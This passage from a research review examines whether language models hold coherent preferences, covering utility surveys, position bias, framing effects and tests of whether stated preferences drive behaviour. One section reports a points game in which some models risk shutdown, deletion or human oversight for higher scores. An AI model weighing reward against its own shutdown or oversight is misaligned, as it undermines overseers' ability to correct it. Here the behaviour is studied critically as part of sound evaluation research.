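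Even with reasoning, Qwen3-4B had some odd preferences. People usually demand more to sell an object than they would pay to buy it, which only makes them reluctant to trade. Qwen3-4B named lower selling prices than buying prices, so a trader could use it as a money pump by selling it a mug at the higher price, buying the mug back at the lower one, and repeating. Its attitude to risk also depended on the prompt. When the researchers told it to feel afraid, it almost never gambled, yet instructions of this kind only modestly reduced its compliance with the four conditions, so a model can score well on coherence even when its preferences depend heavily on the prompt.

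Buchanan and Foster tested a different list of conditions on twelve models without reasoning. Each question offered investment portfolios with stated expected returns and standard deviations (a measure of risk), and the model had to choose one by answering with a single letter. A score of 1 means full compliance.

| Condition | What the model has to do | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
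| Completeness | Answer with one of the permitted letters | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Choose both letters equally often when they label the same portfolio | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favour a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Favour A over C after favouring A over B and B over C | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Switch preference somewhere along a path from a worse portfolio to a better one | 1.000 | 1.000 |
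| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one is added | 0.122 | 0.920 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest transitivity score, 0.857, although Buchanan and Foster's text gives the lowest as 0.957. Random choices would score about 0.5 on this test because it only counts triples whose first two choices point the same way. Haiku's score is well above that, but about one in seven of those triples still formed a cycle.

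The last condition in the table tests whether adding an option that nobody should want changes the odds between the original two portfolios. Despite its name, it is not von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition. GPT-4o scored about 0.3, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of nearly six. That need not reverse a preference. Odds of 20 to 1 could fall to about 3.5 to 1, and the model would still usually make the same choice. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not. This is a problem for Thurstone utilities, because the distance between two outcomes is calculated from the strength of the preference between them.

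All twelve models were averse to risk, but to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster's estimates imply that Qwen 3 (8B) would choose a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation over one with a 6% return and a 10% standard deviation, while Ministral 3 would choose the safer one. Both preferences can be coherent, so an investor cannot use a coherence score to decide which model to use.

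### How much a good fit proves

Perhaps the most common worry about these surveys is that finding a utility function shows little, because one exists for any complete and transitive ranking of a fixed list, whatever produced the ranking. A statistical model with 1,000 adjustable parameters may also fit 8,965 comparisons partly by chance.

Mazeika and colleagues convincingly answer the worry that their results arose by chance. They tested their predictions on pairs that they had not used for fitting, and the same procedure failed on random answers. But random answers are the easiest alternative to rule out. A model that ranked outcomes alphabetically, or by how cheerful they sound, would also be highly predictable and have no cycles in its preferences. The ranking by cheerfulness would even look sensible, with the asteroid near the bottom and the fall in poverty near the top. Comparing the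 fitted utilities with simple rankings like these would be more informative.

High held-out accuracy can also hide errors among close pairs when many other pairs are easy, as they are in a list that includes both kayaks and asteroids. Tests that vary an option in small steps are better at finding these errors.

The researchers also tested whether the ranking depends on superficial features of the question. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the request, changed the labels, and placed the questions after long passages about software. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities remained highly correlated throughout, so the overall ranking is unlikely to be a by-product of one prompt. Individual choices may still be unstable, because many close pairs can change places without much effect on a correlation across hundreds of outcomes. The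 checks also do not show where the ranking came from, since even an alphabetical ranking of the English descriptions would pass most of them.

### Indifference and refusal

Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but forced choice prevents models from declining to rank two outcomes, which would be the most direct evidence of incompleteness. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends", they gave one of these answers to between 48.2% and 100% of questions about stated preferences. "Depends" may mean only that the question omits something important, so not all of these answers show indifference. Still, a ranking of 500 outcomes looks less like a settled value system if the model would have declined to rank many of them.

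*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that, in tests of social bias, adding a neutral option rarely changed a model's preferences by more than five percentage points, once the neutral answers were excluded. The two results are compatible, because a model might decline half the questions and still favour the same options when it does choose. Forced choice may therefore get the direction of preferences roughly right while greatly overstating how many preferences the model has. The random baseline and robustness checks in *Utility Engineering* do not address this, because they all force a choice.

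### Answering with the same letter

Mazeika and colleagues address position bias by averaging the answers from both orders of the options. A model that always answers "A" therefore scores 50% for each outcome, which they interpret as indifference. In their example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it chose the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car in both orders at $1,000. This closely resembles the behavior of a buyer who values the car at roughly $3,000 and defaults to "A" when the options are close.

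In Buchanan and Foster's reflexivity test, both letters labelled the same portfolio, and GPT-4o chose the same letter nearly every time. This adds to the evidence that models settle on a letter when they have no reason to prefer either option.

However, models may also settle on a letter for other reasons. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, compare this to a student who always marks the first answer without reading the question. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas and counted how often the letter a model usually chose stayed the same when the options changed places. For Claude Opus 4.8, accessed through Anthropic's subscription software, this happened on 61% of dilemmas. The rate fell to 39% when they accessed the model directly and to 22% when they also let it reason. An indifferent model would keep the same letter on about 34% of dilemmas by chance.

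The model also became much more decisive after the change in access, even before it could reason. Won and colleagues argue that the original score of 50% could have reflected either a balanced view or a failure to engage with the question. They do not claim that reasoning reveals a model's true values.

Mazeika and colleagues' other evidence also doesn't show whether a model that keeps choosing "A" is indifferent or has ignored the question. They found that utilities fit better when averaged over both orders, and called this strong evidence that position effects express indifference. But averaging removes the effect of a habit of choosing "A" whatever its cause, so the fit should improve even if the model has ignored the question. The car example is more persuasive because it shows that GPT-4o responds to the options on either side of the supposed point of indifference. Researchers would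 need similar evidence for other pairs before treating every choice of the same letter in both orders as indifference.

### Rankings learned from text

Models may also be repeating a ranking that is common in their training text. Most writers treat disease as bad and money as good, and a model that predicts text well will learn this. Its answers would then be coherent even if it didn't care about anything. This could also explain the correlation with MMLU scores, since a model that has learned more about the world should also have learned more about what people value.

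The February 2025 version of *Utility Engineering* suggested that models may develop utilities that do not "purely mirror training data", but the conference version drops that sentence. Both versions report that more capable models have more similar utilities, and both suggest that overlapping training data is a cause. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a utility function has far more structure than a simple bias and can guide behaviour. This is a reasonable reply to the view that learned values cannot be real, since people also learn many of their values from others, and this is not usually taken to make those values fake.

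A consistent ranking is not evidence that a model has values beyond the ones it learned to describe. Tests that use translation, rewording or random baselines cannot settle the question, because a ranking learned from text should pass all of them. Someone who has memorized a restaurant guide can rank every restaurant in town consistently, in several languages, without wanting to eat at any of them. We would have to observe where she eats to find out whether she has a preference.

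## Tests that vary the options, their order and their wording

Researchers change one thing at a time to find inconsistencies that broad surveys miss. They improve an option slightly, swap the order of two options or reword a question, then check whether the model's answer changes when it should and stays the same otherwise.

### Improving an option in steps

Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list and rewrote each one as a "ladder" of seven grades that differ in a single valued feature. A ladder might run from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one, with the original outcome in the middle. They compared every grade with the same 30 alternatives and asked about each pair 20 times, so the 100 ladders required about 420,000 questions per model.

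A better generator should never do worse against the same alternative. Suppose a model picks a good generator over a kayak, but picks the kayak over an excellent generator. When asked directly, it prefers the excellent generator to the good one. Its preferences then form a cycle:

- Excellent generator ≻ good generator ≻ kayak ≻ excellent generator.

A smaller dip may not reverse any preference. If the model picks the good generator over the kayak 90% of the time and the excellent one over the kayak 80% of the time, it still usually prefers either generator to the kayak. But if it *always* prefers the excellent generator to the good one, any transitive ranking that puts the good generator above the kayak also puts the excellent one above it. The model should therefore pick the excellent generator over the kayak at least as often as it picks the good one, even if it switches between rankings.

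A ladder passes the strict test against an alternative if its win rate never falls from one grade to the next. For the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with reasoning both off and on, the table shows how often ladders passed this test and how often they passed a gentler one, which requires a statistically significant upward trend across the seven grades.

| Model | Strict test, reasoning off | Strict test, reasoning on | Upward trend, reasoning off | Upward trend, reasoning on |
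|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning greatly improved the strict scores of the three GPT-5.4 models, made little difference to Opus and Nemotron, and lowered GLM's score. GPT-5.4 scored lower than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini both with and without reasoning, which does not fit Mazeika and colleagues' finding that more capable models are more coherent. Ajayi and colleagues caution that the effect of size is hard to isolate because developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones.

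The strict score averaged 59.5% across all 16 model configurations, but less strict measures gave much better results. The best-fitting curve that only rises or only falls explained an average of 93% of the variation in win rates. In the held-out test, the real grades predicted missing choices significantly better than shuffled ones for 95.1% of the combinations of ladder and model. The AUC, which is the chance that the prediction ranks a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss, averaged 0.918 with the real grades and 0.664 with shuffled ones. So the models respond to the feature that varies, but often not at every step.

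### What the strict test can show

Chance alone can cause many failures. Ajayi and colleagues give win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 as an example of a coherent pattern. If these were a model's true probabilities of choosing each grade, and its 20 answers about each grade were independent, its observed win rates would pass the strict test only about 40% of the time. A perfectly coherent model could therefore score lower than 14 of the 16 configurations.

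The models that Ajayi and colleagues tested probably varied much less than this, because they were run at temperature 0, which makes a model nearly always give its most probable answer. Ten repeats of a question then mostly produce the same answer, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the dips. But this also means that the trend test overstates the evidence for a trend, because it treats the 20 answers as independent. Ajayi and colleagues describe two checks that would help show how many failures could be due to noise, but they report no results for either.

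A model can also pass the strict test by ignoring the feature. If it always answered "A", every grade would win exactly half the time and the model would score 100%. None of the models was this bad, since those tested on direct comparisons between grades picked the higher one at least 90.8% of the time, but a milder version of the problem may affect the results. Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the best strict score but also the fewest upward trends, and its average win rates barely change between grades. Reasoning also made upward trends less common in all three GPT-5.4 models, so some of their improvement may come from curves becoming flat. A flat curve is coherent if the alternative is far better or far worse than every grade, but it is weak evidence that a model values the feature consistently.

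The ladders may be faulty. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, human reviewers picked out 35 for revision, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged them. GPT-5.5 had to prefer higher grades in direct comparisons, put all seven grades in the right order, and decide whether each step changed only the intended feature. Of 146 ladders, 9 clearly passed this last check at every step, 22 clearly failed, and 115 were inconclusive. Ajayi and colleagues excluded the clear failures but did not exclude the inconclusive ladders for this reason, so at least 91 of the final 100 had inconclusive results.

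This would matter more if the tested models disagreed with the judge about which grades are better. GPT-5.4 without reasoning picked the higher grade in 99.0% of direct comparisons but passed the strict test only 41.3% of the time, so faulty ladders probably do not explain most of that gap. The test would be more convincing if it counted a dip only when the same model directly preferred the higher of the two grades.

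Even then, a dip under forced choice could come from a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, rather than from incoherent preferences.

Models did best on ladders about life and species and worst on those about religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing real disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but the comparison uses only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species.

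### Ranking moral wrongs

Wasson and colleagues avoided sampling noise by reading a model's probabilities for the answers "1" and "2" directly. They asked five models, all with reasoning off, which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical wellbeing. Each set of 21 questions compared every pair among seven acts. Each model answered 12 sets, covering six levels of severity, each in two orders of presentation.

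| Model | Sets that fit a single order | Sets that fit one decisively | Sets that fit a mixture of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 |

If a coin flip decided which act the model favoured in each pair, only 0.24% of sets would fit a single order. In fact 60% did, so the models' answers were far from random. But only 8 sets had an order that the model followed at least 90% of the time on every pair.

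The mixture results make the choices look more inconsistent than they are, because a model that always picks x over y and y over z fails the mixture test even if it picks x over z 99% of the time. Some sets that decisively fit a single order also failed the test, so small deviations may explain some of the 47 failures.

The effect of presentation order is more worrying. Swapping the two acts in every question changed the model's ranking or its violations of transitivity in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some changes were small, as when GPT-5.2 only swapped sanctity and authority, which were adjacent in its ranking at the highest severity level. Others were drastic. In one order, Grok ranked deliberately running over a squirrel as the worst of seven acts and a coach's wife sponsoring a bake sale for her husband's rival team as the least bad. In the other order, it ranked the bake sale as worse than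 running over the squirrel.

If a model's answers fit a ranking only because it always picks the first act, they will fit the opposite ranking when the acts swap places. Llama 4's results were close to this pattern at the fifth severity level, where its two rankings were almost exact opposites. Position bias may therefore have produced some of the 36 apparent successes. To show that a ranking reflects the acts themselves, researchers need to find it in both orders.

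### Averages that look coherent

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets, the answers of every model except Llama 4 fit both a single order and a mixture. These four models all ranked violations of physical care as worst and disloyalty as least bad. The change was greatest for Gemini, because none of its 12 sets fit a mixture but their average did.

Wasson and colleagues add that for Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and GPT-5.2, these averaged rankings match none of the individual sets. This is true of the first three, but their detailed results show that GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is the same as its ranking at the fourth severity level, in both orders.

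An average over many acts can describe a model's general tendency. It is misleading only if people assume that the model applies the averaged ranking in each decision. Even the general tendency may have little to do with moral principles. Human raters judged the violations of physical care more severe than the acts of disloyalty at every level, so a model that tracked only severity would also rank physical care above loyalty.

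### Why a reversal is close to a contradiction

A cycle involves judgments about three pairs of options, and we can call it inconsistent only if we assume transitivity, which Rachels and Temkin have questioned. A reversal involves just one pair. Grok's rankings imply that running over the squirrel is worse than holding the bake sale, and also that holding the bake sale is worse than running over the squirrel. These cannot both be true, but because that follows from the meaning of "worse" and not from a logical word such as "not", the reversal is not quite a logical contradiction. It is still closer to one than a cycle is, and someone who gave up transitivity could still object to it.

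A change of mind, which might explain a person's reversal, does not explain the models' reversals, because the model is the same both times and only the order of the options differs. Indifference better explains some of them. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio choices, position mattered mainly when the two options were close in value, as one would expect from indifference. Indifference could also explain why GPT-5.2 swapped two neighbouring principles, but it does not explain Grok's answers about the squirrel well.

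Position effects also depend on the test. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas with ten possible responses, each representing a cultural region, and describes the overall effect of position as negligible. But models chose the responses for nine of the ten regions more often than expected when they were listed first. When models chose the Confucian Asia response, it was listed first 15.6% of the time, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The results pool all 17 models, so opposite biases in different models could cancel out.

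Wasson and colleagues' results might have been better with reasoning enabled. When Won and colleagues accessed DeepSeek-V4-Flash in a way that left little room for reasoning, it gave the same letter in both orders on all 18 of their dilemmas. With reasoning enabled, it did so on only 22% of the dilemmas, less often than would be expected if it were indifferent between the options.

### Changing the answer format

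*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reports that Rozen and colleagues found in 2024 that language models showed a coherent structure of values only when told to answer as a particular person. Otherwise, the models' values seemed to depend on the prompt.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested changes that should not affect anyone's opinion. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and varied whether the answer scale started at "not at all important" or "very important" and whether the model had to answer with a number or the full text. These changes often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. So a researcher who used only one format could mistake its effect for a cultural difference.

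Khan and colleagues also asked models to rate cover letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, and the role affected which cultural styles the models preferred. They think the role should not change how a model judges a letter's quality. This is less clear than the case of the reversed scale, because a coach and a manager can reasonably look for different things. Andrews recommends testing consistency only within a role.

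They asked GPT-4o to compare the value of the lives of people from 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured people from some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When the scale included a fifth, neutral option, it answered "no preference" every time.

The neutral answers make it harder to believe that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life. But they do not show that it values all lives equally, because a model that had only learned to avoid ranking nationalities would answer the same way. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of fitting utility curves, so they did not test the ten-to-one ratio.

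Another method is to ask about the same trait in opposite ways. A person who worries a lot should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". Someone who tends to agree with everything will agree with both. Across respondents, agreement with the two kinds of statement will correlate negatively if people differ mainly in how much they worry, and positively if they differ mainly in how readily they agree.

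Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, compared 56 models with 20,993 people on five personality traits. The correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 for people and from +0.61 to +0.81 for models. Bias toward one end of the scale accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models. This is strong evidence against using such scores to compare models' personalities, but weaker evidence that models lack stable traits, because models with similar traits would also differ mainly in their bias. The study covers personality and attitudes to risk, so it does not directly show how much bias affects moral judgments.

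### "Should" and "should not"

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested 16 models on 14 dilemmas, using moral claims that differ by a single "not". In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability. The models had to agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store".

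On most views, these claims cannot both be true. But they can both be false, if robbing the store is permissible but not required. A model that accepts both is therefore inconsistent, while a model that rejects both may not be.

Elkins and Chun's main result concerns four small models with publicly available parameters. Across the dilemmas, the models agreed that someone should do the proposed action 24% of the time, and disagreed that the person should *not* do it 77% of the time. Elkins and Chun count both answers as endorsing the action, so adding "not" seems to triple the endorsement rate. But the models mostly rejected both claims, which is consistent if they treat the action as optional.

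Elkins and Chun reply that human coders found this permissive view in only 1 of 198 sampled answers, which is a good reason to doubt that the models thought the actions were optional. The coders also found that many apparent endorsements came with reasoning that opposed the action. These models seem to have answered "disagree" because they disagreed with the action, even when the sentence also opposed it. This mistake about the question does not show that they hold contradictory moral views. Based on the human coding, estimated support for the action across all 16 models was 34% with "should" and 26% with "should not", a much smaller difference than for the four small models.

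Elkins and Chun also tested longer sentences, such as a claim that the repairman should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store. The four small models always rejected claims of this form. These answers need not match the models' answers about the robbery alone, because the longer sentences also mention what the robbery would achieve, so Elkins and Chun do not treat the results as effects of negation alone.

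### When new wording makes a new option

Broome's rule for outcomes suggests a similar rule for questions: two wordings present different options if the change could give someone a good reason to answer differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) provide useful examples in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They asked four models who was at fault in 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, then changed the posts or the instructions.

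| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Minor edits, such as changing the weather | 7.5% |
| Adding a persuasive remark, such as the narrator admitting to similar behaviour before | 10.8% |
| Changing the point of view or removing the forum's style | 24.3% |
| Asking for an explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to a separate system message | 22.5% |

Minor edits affect the models' verdicts no more than ordinary variation between runs does. When the researchers ran the same post three times, at least one verdict differed in 8.3% of cases.

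Some of the persuasive remarks add evidence, so a changed verdict is not necessarily inconsistent. For example, a model can reasonably become more critical if the narrator admits to having behaved this way before.

Changes in point of view are harder to classify. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts and agreed that all preserved the original moral conflict. But a first-person account gives only one side of a quarrel, while a third-person account can sound like a neutral observer's report, so a reader may have reason to trust them differently even if they describe the same events. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also suggest that models use the point of view as a clue about the social context.

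Moving the instructions does not justify a different verdict, because it adds no information about who did what. Asking for an explanation first might help the model correct a hasty verdict, but two verdicts that blame different people for the same events cannot both be right.

Many of the changed verdicts were probably close calls. Across all the edits to the posts, 54.0% of verdicts that nobody was at fault changed, compared with 8.9% of verdicts that blamed only the other person. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models on a sample of 1,200 texts, 19.4% of the models' verdicts still changed.

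## Whether stated preferences carry over to what AI models do

Surveys cannot distinguish a model that has learned what people value from one with preferences of its own. Some researchers have therefore tested whether models act on what they say they prefer. Economists use "revealed preference" for a preference shown by a choice whose consequences the chooser bears, but AI researchers often use the term more loosely. Buchanan and Foster, for example, count a single output letter as a revealed preference. In *Alignment Revisited* (2025), Gu, Wang and Han compare the general principles a model endorses with its choices in specific scenarios. They might ask a model whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then tell it that it controls a trolley heading for five people.

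Wang and colleagues object that the second question is as hypothetical as the first, since a model is unlikely to infer that it is really steering a trolley. This seems right. The comparison tests whether a model's general judgments fit its particular ones, but not whether the model acts on either.

### A game with threats

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) gave models choices that had consequences within a story. The prompt told each model to maximize its points, and the model received 1, 2 or 3 points by picking that number. Picking 3 also brought one of five penalties, with severity ranging from 0 to 10: less computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or deletion. A sixth version had no penalty, but picking 2 earned the model free time. The researchers ran each prompt 50 times at each level on eight models, which gave 48 combinations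 of model and scenario.

A model that weighs points against a penalty should take the 3 points less often as the penalty gets worse. Mikaelson and colleagues counted a combination as coherent if the effect was fairly large and the trend never reversed. Of the 48 combinations, 5 (10.4%) qualified, 17 showed a weak trade-off, and 26 (54.2%) showed none. Deletion produced some of the clearest results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the 3 points until the severity reached about 5, while Claude 4.1 Opus gave them up at any severity above 0.

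Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that current models lack unified preferences, but their categories probably understate how coherent the choices were. If a model takes the 3 points whatever the penalty, they record no trade-off, although the model is following its instructions and its preferences could be perfectly coherent. Their "weak" category includes GPT-4o's choices about deletion, which ranged from one extreme to the other but did not change steadily. Ajayi and colleagues' strict test probably understates coherence in the same way.

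The game also does not show whether models would give anything up to avoid deletion, because a model that picks 3 is not actually deleted. Wang and colleagues therefore classify the results as stated preferences.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues made their 20 models carry out their choices. Each model had to name option A or B on the first line of its answer and then start on the task it had chosen. There were three experiments:

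- **Long and short tasks.** Models chose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. Three kinds of task were tedious, such as converting temperatures, and three were creative, such as writing crossword clues.
- **Questions.** Models chose which of two questions to answer. The list had 180 real questions from the website Quora and 20 synthetic "leisure" questions.
- **Professional work.** Models chose between tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI collection of realistic assignments from 44 occupations. The researchers cut off the work after 300 tokens (words or parts of words) to save money, but the models did not know this when they chose.

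Models chose the shorter version of a task more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks with equally long outputs. This difference grew with capability among the nine models that always reason before answering (correlation 0.83). The trend was less certain among the nine that never do (correlation 0.58, p = 0.10).

Nearly every model favoured leisure questions most, followed by requests to explain a concept or solve a technical problem. All 20 models tended to avoid ethical judgments and product recommendations. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues' estimates imply that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one with a low risk of an unwelcome answer only about 14% of the time. Among professional tasks, models favoured scientific and technical work and avoided real estate.

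The preference for leisure is hard to interpret. The researchers created the leisure questions by letting models write on any topic, then having Llama 3.3 70B invent a question that each essay might answer. These were the only questions in the main list that a language model had written. Models may have preferred them for their style, or because they lead to text that models tend to produce anyway. Neither tendency is much like wanting time off, though both count as preferences under Wang and colleagues' broad definition.

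### Capability and position bias

More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions. The correlation between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67, which supports Mazeika and colleagues' finding for stated preferences. However, position bias explains part of this result. If the options appear in random order, a model that always picks the first one will produce cycles about as often as coin flips would. The table gives the results without the most biased models, those that would pick the option in one position at least 76% of the time when the two options were otherwise equal.

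| Choices | Models left | Correlation of cycles with capability | p-value | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 14 | −0.60 | 0.02 | −0.43 | 0.13 |
| Professional tasks | 13 | −0.25 | 0.42 | −0.22 | 0.48 |

The trend for questions became somewhat weaker, and there was no longer clear evidence of a trend for professional tasks. With so few models left, even a real trend would be hard to detect.

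Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because they think a cycle is incoherent whether it comes from position bias or from inconsistent preferences. That describes the choices fairly, but if a model ignores the content of its options, its choices don't show that it has conflicting preferences about them. Some of the improvement in capable models may therefore come from considering both options properly. Models that reasoned did have much smaller position biases on average.

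The finding that more capable models have stronger preferences is more reliable, because Wang and colleagues removed the estimated effect of position before calculating preference strength. Preference strength had a correlation with capability of 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for professional tasks.

Making models do the work gives each choice a consequence, but it does not show that the consequence affected the choice. Asking the same questions hypothetically would help test this. If the answers were the same, the experiment might be measuring what models say about tasks, and then whether they follow an instruction to continue.

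### Offering models what they say they want

People show that they care about an outcome partly by working harder for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do the same. They first asked seven models to choose between outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and enacting political policies. Utilities fitted to these choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in every area. The rankings also made sense in at least one respect, since saving more members of a group almost always had higher utility than saving fewer.

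The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. In the prompt, each task was a competition, and a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the entries without seeing the outcomes.

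Entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance. If preferred outcomes motivated the models, these entries should have won more often. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for them, and larger differences in utility did not reliably raise their win rate.

Zhou and Ackerman also ran several control comparisons. An exhortation to make a maximum effort worked far better than any preferred outcome.

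| Entry counted as winning | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Exhortation to make an effort | Same prompt without the exhortation | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| Preferred outcome | The exhortation's baseline prompt | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

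### What the controls rule out

The exhortation improved the results in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, which shows that the models could vary the quality of their writing and that the judges could detect the difference. Models also wrote worse when success would lead to something harmful, such as funding for bioweapons research, even after the researchers removed refusals. This shows that models also respond to consequences described in this kind of prompt.

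The last row of the table is evidence against the possibility that the models were already doing their best. Preferred outcomes produced no better writing than the baseline prompt, but the exhortation easily beat that baseline, so there was room for improvement. The exhortation could instead have changed how the models interpreted the request. A model might do its best to write the kind of essay people usually ask for, and write a longer, more elaborate one only when the user demands it. The exhortation did produce longer texts with rarer words, which gives this explanation some support. But every prompt already described a competition, which should have been enough to indicate that quality mattered.

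Models probably try their best by default on some other tasks. Ackerman writes in *Do LLMs have desires*, a LessWrong post, that urging models in a similar way did not improve their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. The writing tasks suit the experiment because the models did not do their best on them by default.

Disbelief is harder to rule out. A model may doubt that a sponsor will save a thousand lives in return for a good essay. Ackerman replies in the comments that harmful outcomes, presented in the same kind of prompt, did change the writing. But a model trained not to help with bioweapons might write badly when the promised outcome involves them, even if it thought the sponsor was fictional, so this does not show that models believed the promises. Ackerman also says that the models' written reasoning rarely expressed suspicion, which is better evidence,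 although a model may not mention every doubt.

Training may also have removed the link between preference and effort. Developers train these models to help users whatever their purpose, except when helping would cause harm. A model could then prefer one outcome to another and still work equally hard for both, like a doctor who treats friends and strangers with the same care. Zhou and Ackerman did not test models without this training.

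The one exception to the overall result is that the preferred side won 57.3% of the time among the tenth of comparisons with the largest difference in utility. According to Ackerman, this came entirely from the policy outcomes and seems to reflect worse writing for policies that the models disliked. So the experiment is good evidence that preferred outcomes do not make these seven models write better, but it leaves open whether strongly disliked outcomes sometimes make them write worse.

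### Advice, refusals and test scores

Preferences might affect what a model recommends even if they don't affect how well it works. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rank entities that could receive donations. The rankings from two different methods correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. The researchers then tested several kinds of behaviour in separate conversations.

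| Behaviour | Relationship with the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Recommending one of two entities for a donation | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred entities, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions to win money for an entity | Two models did slightly better for preferred entities, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference |
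| Longer tasks that required tools | No significant effect in any model |

The correlations between stated preferences and advice are very high, but the two sets of questions were also very similar. A model that says it prefers one charity to another has almost answered which one a user should support. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which Slama and colleagues say may have given the models permission to use their own preferences. The result still matters to users, who may not know that the advice follows the model's own stated ranking, but it is weaker evidence that the ranking motivates the model.

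Refusals are more informative because the models had no instruction to base them on their preferences. But a tendency to avoid controversy might make a model both rank controversial entities low and be reluctant to discuss them, without either causing the other. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations do not establish causation.

The reading questions are closer to Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, because correct answers would win money for a named entity. Even the model with the strongest positive correlation gained less than one percentage point in accuracy, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The tests with longer tasks used only ten entities per model and could easily have missed an effect of that size.

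Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations for the weak effects on performance, both consistent with their results. Training models to be helpful may suppress the influence of their preferences, or the preferences may be shallow associations learned from text. The first would be more worrying, because suppressed preferences could reappear in situations that the training did not cover.

### What models say about their own priorities

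Some experiments compare a model's decisions with its description of how it decides. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used simplified medical cases involving heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. A model estimated the probability p that a patient had a condition. Separately, it decided whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. A rational decision maker picks the option with the lowest expected cost:

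- Diagnosing costs (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm.
- Ruling the condition out costs p × the cost of a missed case.
- Deferring has a fixed cost.

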